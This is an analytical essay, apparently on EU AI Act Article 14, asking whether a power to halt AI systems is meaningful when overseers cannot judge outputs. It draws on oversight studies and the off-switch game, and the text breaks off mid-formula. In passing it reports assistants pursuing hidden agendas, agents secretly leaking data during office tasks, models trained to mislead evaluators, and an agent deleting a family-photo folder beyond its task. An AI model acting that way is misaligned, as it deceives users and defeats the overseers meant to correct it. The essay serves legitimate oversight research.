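# Whether a duty to halt an AI system stays meaningful when its overseers cannot judge its outputs

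## What does the duty to make an AI system stoppable require?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Many of its requirements apply only to high-risk AI systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and the administration of justice. They also include systems that form part of products the EU already regulates for safety, such as medical devices, which Annex I covers. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems while they run, and Article 14(4)(e) requires that they be able to stop them. The overseer is the individual whom the organisation using the system assigns to this task. Halting authority is the recognised power to stop a running system, whatever its holder knows about the system's output. Lawmakers elsewhere have taken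 up the same idea. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites a Korean statute that provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, and a July 2026 bill in the US Congress called the AI Kill Switch Act.

Pressing a stop button takes no expertise, but knowing when to press it may take a great deal. Having the button does not give an overseer evaluative competence, the ability to tell whether a system's output is correct, safe or fit for its purpose. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports a randomised study by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which 40 clinicians diagnosed ruptures of the anterior cruciate ligament on knee MRI scans. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure does not show how often the clinicians went wrong. It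 probably also combines errors that clinicians would have caught by looking harder with errors they would have missed however long they looked. A clinician who would have missed the error anyway can switch the tool off at any moment but cannot tell when to do so.

Perez describes the opposite situation, the red button beside an escalator. Anyone can recognise the hazard without special knowledge, and nobody needs permission to press the button.

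### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, after the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which left the article's wording unchanged. Paragraph 1 requires a design that lets natural persons "effectively" oversee the system during use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, particularly risks that persist after the provider has met the AI Act's other requirements. Oversight is therefore partly a safeguard against risks that the rules on testing, data quality and accuracy have failed to catch.

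Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do.

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Kind of ability |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation, including to detect and address anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance | Understanding |
| (b) | Remain aware of the possible tendency to over-rely on the output (automation bias) | Awareness of one's own bias |
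| (c) | Interpret the output correctly, with the tools and methods available | Understanding |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Power over a single use or output |
| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure | Power over the running system |

Stopping an AI system is different from overriding it. Overriding means disregarding or reversing one output while the system keeps running. If a clinician rejects an AI tool's reading of one knee scan, the next patient's scan still goes through the tool. Stopping the system means losing all its later outputs, good and bad. Someone who overrides a diagnosis normally has to replace it with another, and so needs a view of the case, but stopping the tool requires no alternative diagnosis, at least not at that moment.

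Point (e) offers two alternatives. Intervening in the system's operation could mean slowing it down or taking over manual control, which requires some skill. Interrupting it requires a button and a procedure that ends in a safe state, where neither the stopped system nor anything that depended on it does further harm. Because the point joins these alternatives with "or", a provider who fits only the stop control seems to satisfy it. Perez complains that such requirements seldom specify who may stop the system, when they may stop it, or what counts as safe.

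The list's wording supports a sharp division between knowledge and power. Points (a) and (c) require that the overseer be able to "properly understand", "duly monitor" and "correctly interpret", with adverbs that set a standard of success. Points (d) and (e) contain no such adverb, so an overseer who reverses a sound output, or halts a system that was working well, has still used the powers they describe.

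However, even the points about understanding fall short of evaluative competence. An overseer can correctly interpret a score of 0.8 as the tool's estimate that the ligament has torn without knowing whether it has. The duty to monitor comes closer, since an overseer who detects anomalies and dysfunctions will catch some bad outputs, but a wrong diagnosis that looks like every other diagnosis would not register as an anomaly.

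Paragraph 5 of the same article explicitly requires a check for correctness in remote biometric identification, the matching of people's faces or other bodily features against a database from a distance. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. (The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.) Paragraph 4 does not require this kind of verification for other high-risk systems. This makes it harder to read a general duty of verification into the words "correctly interpret", though it does not prove that the legislators were content with overseers who cannot judge outputs.

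The provider must supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do all five things. The word "enabled" makes this a duty about design and supply, and it does not itself oblige overseers to use the abilities they are given. The words "appropriate and proportionate" mean that the extent of each ability depends on the case, and paragraph 3 adds that oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. A tool that ranks university applicants, for example, need not come with the same controls or explanations as a system that controls a physical process.

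The preamble to the Act is more explicit about what the overseer should know. *Recital 73* treats it as essential, "as appropriate", that high-risk systems include mechanisms to guide and inform the overseer in deciding "if, when and how to intervene", or whether to stop the system "if it does not perform as intended". This is the closest the Act comes to describing a trigger, the evidence or event that justifies a stop. An overseer can apply it only by observing both how the system performs and what was intended. The recital also calls, where appropriate, for built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override and for a system that responds to its human operator, but these measures protect the stop control from the system without informing the overseer. Recitals guide the interpretation of a regulation but are not binding, so the Act's clearest statement that the decision to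 stop should be informed is in the part with the least legal force.

### Who must provide the ability, and from what date

The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider must build the capability to oversee and stop the system, or identify measures for the deployer to take. Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* then requires the deployer, who uses the system under its own authority, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

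Neither provision places a duty to stop on the overseer personally, though Article 26(5) obliges the deployer to suspend use in certain circumstances.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The Act's high-risk rules were to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them on the grounds that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows the same dates. A scan-reading tool that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device would fall under the later date.

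Older systems may be exempt for much longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A credit-scoring system that a private bank bought in 2026 and never redesigned could therefore operate indefinitely without any Article 14 duty. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

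The Omnibus also changed rules that affect the oversight duty in Article 14. Machinery is no longer directly subject to the Act, so the duty will apply to AI-driven machines through the EU's separate machinery regulation. The Commission must write matching requirements into that regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission is to specify by August 2027 where existing product law already protects people at least as well as the Act, and there it may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14. The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, which had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures that support its development, but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Article 26(2) still requires competent overseers for high-risk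 systems, but the general rule that would have supported this requirement is gone.

No settled standard yet specifies the details. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (April 2025) said that European and international standards bodies were still developing standards for testing the Article 14 abilities. The delay in producing standards was one of the legislators' reasons for the postponement fifteen months later.

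### Causal power and epistemic access

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) explains how an overseer's abilities combine to reduce risk. According to the paper, a person can reduce risk reliably only if some action exists that would avert it and they are able to carry that action out. They must also know that the risk is imminent and which action would help, and they must want to help. The paper derives four conditions from these requirements and argues that an overseer is effective if and only if all four are met.

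Causal power is the power to make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer lacks it, and so does a person whose stop button is broken or whose objections the organisation routinely ignores. Sterz and colleagues call such false choices "pseudo-options" and distinguish them from real but unattractive options, such as halting a whole production line for fun. By this test, an overseer who can stop a system but has no idea whether to do so has causal power.

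An overseer has epistemic access when they have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". This includes knowing what the system is doing, what state it is in, the possible risks and benefits, how they can intervene, what each intervention would lead to, and which result would be best. They may be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation, so long as they know enough to achieve their objectives.

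Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course of action and then follow through. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can a dull job. In the paper's example, a person watches over a fleet of autonomous vehicles for so many uneventful hours that their mind cannot help wandering. Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, which for an overseer means wanting to reduce risk while giving due weight to other interests. Someone who oversees an admissions system and reverses high rankings for applicants of colour out of racism is not an effective overseer, however much power, knowledge and self-control they have.

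All of this comes in degrees, and "effective" means effective enough for the context. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is deliberately vague, and it sets no threshold for how much knowledge is enough.

The paper then maps its conditions onto Article 14(4), using a late draft whose five points are worded as in the law in force. Points (a) and (c) correspond to epistemic access, and points (d) and (e) to causal power and self-control. Point (b), awareness of automation bias, bears on both epistemic access and self-control. Fitting intentions have little direct counterpart in the text. The link between point (e) and self-control seems to me the weak part of this mapping.

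 The bored supervisor of the vehicle fleet may have a perfectly good stop button.

In these terms, Article 14(4)(e) secures causal power but leaves epistemic access open. How much that matters depends on the hazard. Someone who sees a factory robot about to injure a worker can rightly press the stop button without knowing anything about the robot's software. For a tool that assesses university applications, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough if the overseer can overwrite or disregard its output and report problems to the provider. But to recognise a bad ranking, the overseer has to know something about the applicants and about what a fair ranking of them would be. The clinician with the knee scan is in the same position.

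Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. An overseer who has a stop button but lacks the necessary knowledge is therefore not morally responsible for averting the risk, even if the job description says otherwise. They warn against applying this conclusion to legal liability, where definitions of responsibility vary. Their account still lends some support to a worry they report from critics of human oversight, that the person in the loop may serve mainly to legitimise an imperfect system.

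### Whether the Act contemplates an overseer who can only stop

One can object that the puzzle comes from reading point (e) in isolation. It is one of five points in a list that serves the requirement in paragraph 1 that oversight be effective. Stopping a system at random does little to minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, which is the aim in paragraph 2. Recital 73 refers to informed decisions, and Article 26(2) requires competence as well as authority. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, takes a similar view. It defines human oversight as active involvement in monitoring a system's operations and evaluating its decisions, together with the ability to intervene (EDPS, 2025). On this reading, the Act does not contemplate an overseer who can only stop the system, and the presence of one is a sign that the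 provider or the deployer has failed to comply.

This is the better interpretation of the law because it gives every point in the list a purpose and explains why the legislators included understanding alongside the stop button. But it has two weaknesses.

Sterz and colleagues conclude from the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" that not every listed measure has to be fully implemented in every high-risk system, and that even which requirements apply depends on the individual case. A provider could therefore argue that detailed understanding is out of proportion for a given system, while a stop control is cheap and obviously appropriate. The argument may well fail in court, particularly for a dangerous system, but the text does not rule it out. Enforcement could also favor stop controls over understanding, because an inspector can test a stop button. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy,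 points out that a regulator can hardly verify whether a person is really capable of overriding a system, and mostly sees whether the deployer assigned someone and trained them. Sterz and colleagues similarly criticize the drafting for being highly concrete about the button but vague about the duty to enable understanding.

The other weakness would remain even if everyone complied in good faith. Suppose the clinician has been thoroughly trained on the tool, knows which injuries it can detect and how often it errs, can explain what its scores mean, and guards against their own tendency to defer to it. This satisfies points (a), (b) and (c) about as fully as their wording requires. If the tool then reports an intact ligament in a scan the clinician finds unclear, the clinician still cannot tell whether the tool is right.

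## How far can people judge the output of a system more capable than they are?

The clinician with the knee scan could not judge whether the output was correct, but an overseer might also assess whether an output harms someone, whether the system has kept to its assigned task, and whether it produced the output in an acceptable way. These four judgements require different knowledge, so a person can lose the ability to make one and still be able to make another. The table applies them to a tool that ranks job applicants.

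| Judgement | Example | What the overseer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Is the first-ranked applicant really the best? | Skill in the task, or a trusted answer to compare with |
| Harmful | Does the ranking disadvantage older applicants? | Knowledge of who is affected and how |
| Within the task | Did the tool reject people when its job was only to rank them? | Knowledge of the assignment and of what the system did |
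| Produced acceptably | Did the tool draw on private social media accounts? | Knowledge of the rules and a view of the process |

An overseer who cannot tell which of two actuaries is better can still notice that the tool has emailed rejections. However, judging harm sometimes depends on judging correctness. A missed ligament tear harms the patient because the reading is wrong, so a clinician who cannot tell whether the reading is correct usually cannot tell whether it is harmful either.

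In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues expect overseers to detect malfunctions and violations of fundamental rights, such as discriminatory decisions. The seminar's group on hiring distinguished the risks of an individual match from aggregate risks such as long-term discrimination. Someone who knows nothing about the jobs may be able to detect discrimination from a table of a year's rankings, even though an expert can seldom detect it from a single ranking.

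In practice, people seem inclined to judge an AI's output by redoing the work themselves. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most participants asked to oversee an AI grader began by marking all the tests and comparing their marks with the AI's. They suggested only later, on reflection, that they could check a subset and look for undeserved points where the AI was known to be weak. Redoing the work is a sound method when the overseer can do it, but it fails when the system is more capable than the overseer.

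### Whether the output is correct

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared lay people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on a wide range of questions. The study recruited 420 people online, let them search the web, and scored their majority answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the people got 44.3 per cent right and the model 68.2 per cent. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions from many disciplines, the scores were 12.5 and 19.3 per cent. The human GPQA score may be inflated, because the study always listed the right answer first. The best systems of late 2026 are far stronger than GPT-5-mini, so they presumably outperform lay overseers by a wider margin.

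People can often recognise a good solution that they could not have produced. Xu and colleagues tested something close to this on the questions where the model was least confident. They showed raters the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, about the same as the model's accuracy on its own. But the gain came mostly from questions that the model had answered correctly, where accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. Where the model was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, too small a change for the study to distinguish from chance. The explanations did little to help people reject wrong answers, which an overseer with the power to override must be able to do.

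In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to an overseer's daily work. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. Self-described beginners fixed it in 16.7 per cent of their cases and advanced programmers in 57.1 per cent, though these groups had only six and seven members. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

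In all but six cases, people did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but in 23 cases that checking was generic, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. One defect made a billing function ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose it, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To think of that test, a person has to know what could go wrong with a bill. In five other cases, people produced evidence of the defect but misread it.

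People's ability to judge such output can improve. After participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, they fixed 51.4 per cent of silent defects, up from 27.8 per cent, mainly because they interpreted the evidence better. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Many overseers never receive such feedback, or receive it months later.

People also face a limit that effort alone does not remove. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) sets out a formal theory of evaluation based on which cases an evaluator can tell apart. If a system can tell apart every pair of cases that its evaluator can, and some other pairs too, the evaluator cannot distinguish it from a system without the extra ability from what they see. Suppose two scans look identical to the clinician and the tool reports a tear in only one. The tool may have picked up a real difference or made a mistake, and the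 clinician cannot tell which by looking at the scans again. A sharper evaluator might be able to tell, but that evaluator would also have limits, and an even sharper one would be needed to certify their judgment.

Experts who cannot verify an answer can sometimes still rule out wrong ones. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a framework for problems whose answers no single person can verify because experts specialise ever more narrowly. A cardiologist, for instance, may be able to rule out a heart condition without knowing what the patient has. The framework combines such weak signals to estimate how well a model performs when nobody has the correct answers. This could help a hospital decide whether to trust a tool in general, but it gives much less help to an overseer judging a single output.

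An older and disputed experiment suggested that training can make systems harder to judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards a model for outputs that people approve of, or that a stand-in for their judgement predicts they would approve of. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. After the training, the models were barely more correct, but the evaluators erred more often:

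| Task and source of reward | Error rate before training | Error rate after training | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings of similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

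Each reading question had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5 per cent is worse than chance. Evaluators reported that the trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and defended them with more consistent arguments.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports major bugs in the code, which in their view made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. In a longer version of the critique, they call their evidence "not comprehensive" because they reran only one setting. The study by Wen and colleagues is therefore unsafe to cite as proof that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. The criticism applies less to the error rates before training, which were already between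 31 and 43 per cent with small models that are not advanced by current standards.

### What happens when people override a better system

An overseer normally sees the system's output and decides whether to keep it. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured how well people and AI performed alone and together. They report differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but it fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI was better.

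In more than 95 per cent of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution. When the task is to choose between fixed options, the joint result then differs from the AI's only where the person chose differently. If the joint result is worse than the AI's alone, those different choices were, on balance, worse than the AI's.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. If people reversed 20 of every 100 AI verdicts, they must have corrected eight errors and spoiled twelve right answers for accuracy to fall from 73 to 69 per cent. In a choice between two options, overriding helps only if more than half of the overridden verdicts were wrong.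 The overseer therefore has to be more discriminating as the system improves. If the system errs in 27 per cent of cases, the overseer has to pick out cases where errors are about twice as common as usual, and if it errs in 5 per cent, cases where they are ten times as common.

With photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, people alone scored 81, and the two together scored 90. The pattern fits Vaccaro and colleagues' hypothesis that people who know a subject better than the AI also know better when to trust it.

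The finding has held up for newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse studies of generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI fell 0.35 short of the better of the two alone, or 0.20 short with outliers removed. The results vary widely between experiments, and the human checks on the automated analysis were small.

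When the system is better at the task, overseers who override it on a general feeling that the answer is wrong tend to lower performance. These averages do not settle whether the power to override is worth having, because they can give a spoiled hotel verdict the same weight as a prevented disaster. The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of the work, though it could not show that the division of labour was the cause. The overseer could, for example, leave correctness to the system and watch for the other three problems.

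### Whether the output is harmful, out of bounds or improperly produced

The best evidence that people can still make these judgements when they can no longer make the first comes from the same study by Xu and colleagues. Raters read transcripts of AI assistants and judged whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. In one set, called Hidden Agenda, the assistant posed as a helpful tutor while pursuing a secret goal, such as getting the user to click a suspicious link. Raters from the pool that scored 12.5 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam did about as well as the model on this set, judging 50 transcripts correctly (83.3 per cent) against the model's 49 (81.7 per cent). People were good at noticing social manipulation, while the model was better at noticing technical threats.

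This result should be discounted somewhat. About two thirds of the transcripts were deceptive, so a rater who always answered "suspicious" would have scored about 64 per cent. The researchers also made the harmless transcripts by cutting real conversations short and having another model write the rest, which may have left clues about which transcripts were harmless.

Results were much worse on a second set, SHADE-Arena. An agent carried out an ordinary office task, such as organising emails, and in some cases also secretly did something harmful, such as leaking information. Raters judged only 42.2 per cent of these transcripts correctly, and the model 57.8 per cent. Calling every transcript suspicious would have been correct about 67 per cent of the time. Raters caught signs that resembled everyday fraud but missed sabotage embedded in routine operations. Lay people seem able to judge harm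 when it looks like something they already know, but they can fail completely when it is technical.

Harm can also come from a task done exactly as instructed. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf, using tasks where one page contained a fact about a person whom the action would hurt. In runs with a DeepSeek model, the agent had always received that page before deciding, yet it took the harmful action in 39 to 87 per cent of runs, depending on where the fact appeared. Someone checking only whether the agent had completed the task would have passed these runs. Spotting the harm required reading the relevant page and caring about the person, but no more skill than the agent had.

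Judging whether a system has stayed within its task takes even less expertise, if the overseer can see what it is doing. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) defines a boundary violation as an agent going beyond what the user understood they had delegated. It also describes a case in which the agent Claude Cowork was cleaning up a user's desktop. The user could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photos had disappeared. Anyone would have recognised the mistake from a list of the files, but without that list even an expert at the same screen would have missed it.

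To judge the method, overseers also need to see it. Developers can give them a trace, a record of the agent's steps, but *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) points out that users must find and define a problem before they can correct it. A full trace makes the problem hard to find, and a summary may omit it. Xu and colleagues removed the models' written reasoning from their transcripts because it would have made deception too easy for both people and AI to detect. Their raters might have done better with that reasoning, at least where it was honest.

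### Output that a machine can check when people cannot

In mathematics, people can sometimes be sure that an output is correct without being able to follow it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than six months. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) explains that the Lean community certified the proof in one day, after several independent checks.

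The check relies on Lean's kernel, a comparatively small program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Applying these rules requires no understanding of fluid flow, so people don't need a series of ever more capable evaluators to check the proof. They still have to confirm that the formal statement of the problem means what mathematicians intend, but they can do this without reading the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes writing such a statement in Lean's shared library for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

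The method is used on some practical software. Amazon's cloud division uses Lean to prove security properties of Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. It then tests the production code against the verified model. These tests can miss defects that a proof would catch, just as every automatic check in the coding experiment missed the silent defects.

A checker of this kind needs an exact definition of a correct output, and the output must contain everything needed to verify it. Diagnosis does not meet the second condition, because the scan and the tool's reading do not establish the state of the ligament, which may become clear only in surgery or as the patient recovers. Hiring meets neither condition, because employers have no exact definition of the best applicant and never learn how the people they rejected would have performed.

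Even research, which has explicit standards, mostly lacks a mechanical checker like Lean's kernel. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested leading AI models on pairs of machine-learning research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and the order of the proposals affected their verdicts. Some design choices can only be settled by running both versions and comparing the results. Human experts also disagree with one another. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three PhD-level reviewers graded 280 runs of an AI research pipeline against a shared rubric. In the main experiment, their agreement averaged 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is respectable for a matter of judgement, but less consistent than Lean's kernel, which should always give the same verdict on the same proof.

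When an agent has access to someone's files or accounts, its work is hard to judge in part because the instruction often doesn't say what to leave alone. A program could check the agent's deletions against a list of protected folders, but a person who asks for a tidy desktop rarely writes such a list first.

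## What is the power to stop worth to someone who knows less than the system?

An overseer who cannot check an output can still stop the system that produced it. Whether this helps depends on which runs they stop, and simple arithmetic shows how well they have to choose.

### The arithmetic of stopping

Suppose a run of the system does harm with probability p. A harmful run causes a loss L, and a harmless run yields a benefit B. The overseer stops a share h of harmful runs (the hit rate) and a share f of harmless runs (the false-alarm rate). Assume for now that a stopped run is worth zero, although real stops cause losses of their own.

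Without an overseer, a run is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average. The overseer avoids the loss L in a proportion ph of all runs and gives up the benefit B in a proportion (1 − p)f. Compared with always letting the system run, the power to stop therefore gains, per run,

phL − (1 − p)fB,

which is positive only if

h/f > (1 − p)B / (pL).

If an overseer stops a share h of harmful runs (the hit rate) and a share f of harmless ones, they are h/f times as likely to stop a harmful run as a harmless one. A high hit rate alone is weak evidence that the overseer can tell the two apart, since someone who stops every run has a hit rate of 100 per cent.

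If a system does harm in one run in a hundred, and the harm is 50 times as large as the benefit of a good run (p = 0.01, L = 50, B = 1), the break-even ratio is 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. The overseer therefore has to stop harmful runs at about twice the rate of harmless ones to break even. An overseer who stops one run in ten at random (h = f = 0.1) avoids 0.05 of harm per run but gives up 0.099 of benefit, a net loss of 0.049. An overseer who stops 60 per cent of harmful runs and 5 per cent of harmless ones has a net gain of 0.25 per run.

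The table shows the average value of a run under four policies, for this loss and for one three times as large.

| Policy | L = 50 | L = 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Always run | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| Stop one run in ten at random | 0.44 | −0.46 |
| Stop 60% of harmful and 5% of harmless runs | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Never run | 0 | 0 |

Random stopping gives a result between always running and never running. When L is 50, each random stop makes things worse on average, so an overseer without a signal does best to leave the system alone. When L is 150, each random stop helps on average, so the overseer does best to stop every run, which amounts to not deploying the system. Without a signal, the power to stop therefore adds nothing to the decision whether to deploy, which someone could have made beforehand without a stop button.

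A good signal can change that decision. When the loss L is 150, the system is not worth running unsupervised, but it is worth running under the overseer who catches 60 per cent of the harm. Because that overseer still misses the other 40 per cent, the system is not worth running even under their supervision once L exceeds about 235.

The signal only has to occur sufficiently more often in harmful runs than in harmless ones, as an unusual number of deleted files might. It does not have to measure the quality of the output. Stopping can also be worthwhile when most stops are needless. In 10,000 runs with L at 50, the good overseer stops 60 of the 100 harmful runs and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. About one stop in nine prevents harm, but those 60 stops prevent a loss of 3,000, which is far more than the 495 lost to needless stops.

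In this example, stopping a run is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is harmful exceeds one in 51, or about 2 per cent. The threshold for overriding one of two possible verdicts was a 50 per cent chance of error. When the potential harm is grave and a needless stop does little harm, an overseer can therefore have good reason to stop a run even with far too little knowledge to override a verdict.

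Nobody knows these quantities exactly. The hit rate is especially hard to measure because harmful runs are rare. If one run in a hundred does harm, an overseer who has watched 500 runs will have seen about five harmful ones, too few to tell whether the overseer catches 60 per cent of them or 20.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but often little real control over it. Similarly, someone who may stop an AI system but has no grounds for stopping any particular action has formal authority but little real authority.

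In their model, a principal, such as a chief executive, hires an agent, such as a division manager, to find a project. At first all the projects look alike, and at least one would be very bad for the principal. Both people can make an effort to find out what the projects are worth, and both may fail. If the principal succeeds, she picks her favourite, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent succeeds, she approves his recommendation, because picking a project blindly would be too dangerous and rejecting them all would earn nothing. The agent then has real authority, although she could overrule him at any time.

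This rubber-stamping is rational only if the agent's favourite project is, on average, good for the principal too. Aghion and Tirole use the term "congruence" for the degree to which this is true. A principal who approves everything for this reason is like the uninformed overseer with L at 50, who does best to leave the system alone.

The model also explains why a principal may choose to remain uninformed. Suppose the agent finds a project nine times in ten, and his favourite is worth 90 per cent as much to the principal as her own. If she approves his proposals without checking them, she gets on average 81 per cent of the best possible result, so full information could add at most 19 per cent. If the agent succeeded only half the time, it could add up to 55 per cent. The more reliable the agent, the less she gains from informing herself, and a principal with too many activities to supervise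 loses control even faster. The same reasoning suggests that overseers will know least about the most reliable systems, including on the rare occasions when those systems fail.

Formal authority can still be worth something to someone who lacks information, because they can use it to get that information. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which one plausible project would harm the principal and the agent can prove what each project is worth. The principal can then refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled out the harmful project. A deployer could likewise keep a system switched off until its provider produces evidence about a suspected fault. This works only if the deployer can verify the evidence and the provider wants the system back in use.

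Aghion and Tirole also describe "contingent delegation", which more closely resembles the stop power in Article 14(4)(e). The agent starts projects without asking, and the principal can review them afterwards and stop them at a cost. She intervenes only when she discovers that a project would harm her enough to justify the cost. She does not have to approve every step, but she still has to find out for herself which projects are bad.

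*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that an AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority, even if managers keep the formal right to sign off. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), human approval has substance only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate a recommendation. Otherwise the approval risks becoming a formality, and the person may take the blame for results they could not control.

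These conditions suit approval, where someone has to endorse a particular recommendation, but stopping can be worthwhile under weaker ones. A person who cannot follow the evidence for a recommendation still has some real authority over whether the system continues if they have an alarm that goes off mainly in harmful runs.

### The off-switch game

Work on AI safety has mostly approached the stop power from the machine's side, by asking when a machine has reason to leave it intact. The standard model comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot has a possible action whose value to a person may be positive or negative. The person knows this value. The robot has only a probability distribution over it, but its goal is to maximise it. The robot moves first and has three choices:

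- It can act at once, bypassing the person.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth zero.
- It can announce the action and wait, and the person then either allows it or switches the robot off.

A rational person allows the robot's action if it is good for them and stops it if it is bad. Waiting for the person's decision therefore prevents bad actions without blocking good ones, so the robot never does better by bypassing the person. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, it does strictly better by waiting.

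Waiting improves on the better of acting and switching off by the smaller of two quantities: the benefit that switching off would lose on average and the harm that acting would cause on average. With the earlier numbers, these are 0.99 and 0.5, so waiting gains 0.5. The stopping formula gives the same result for an overseer who never errs (h = 1 and f = 0).

The reassuring result therefore applies to an overseer who knows more than the machine about the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider less capable people. If the person presses the switch at random, the press carries no information about that value, so the machine never does better by waiting than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off. They give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The toddler could hardly understand a problem with the car's driving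 or respond to it sensibly, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

Between the rational adult and the toddler are people who make mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

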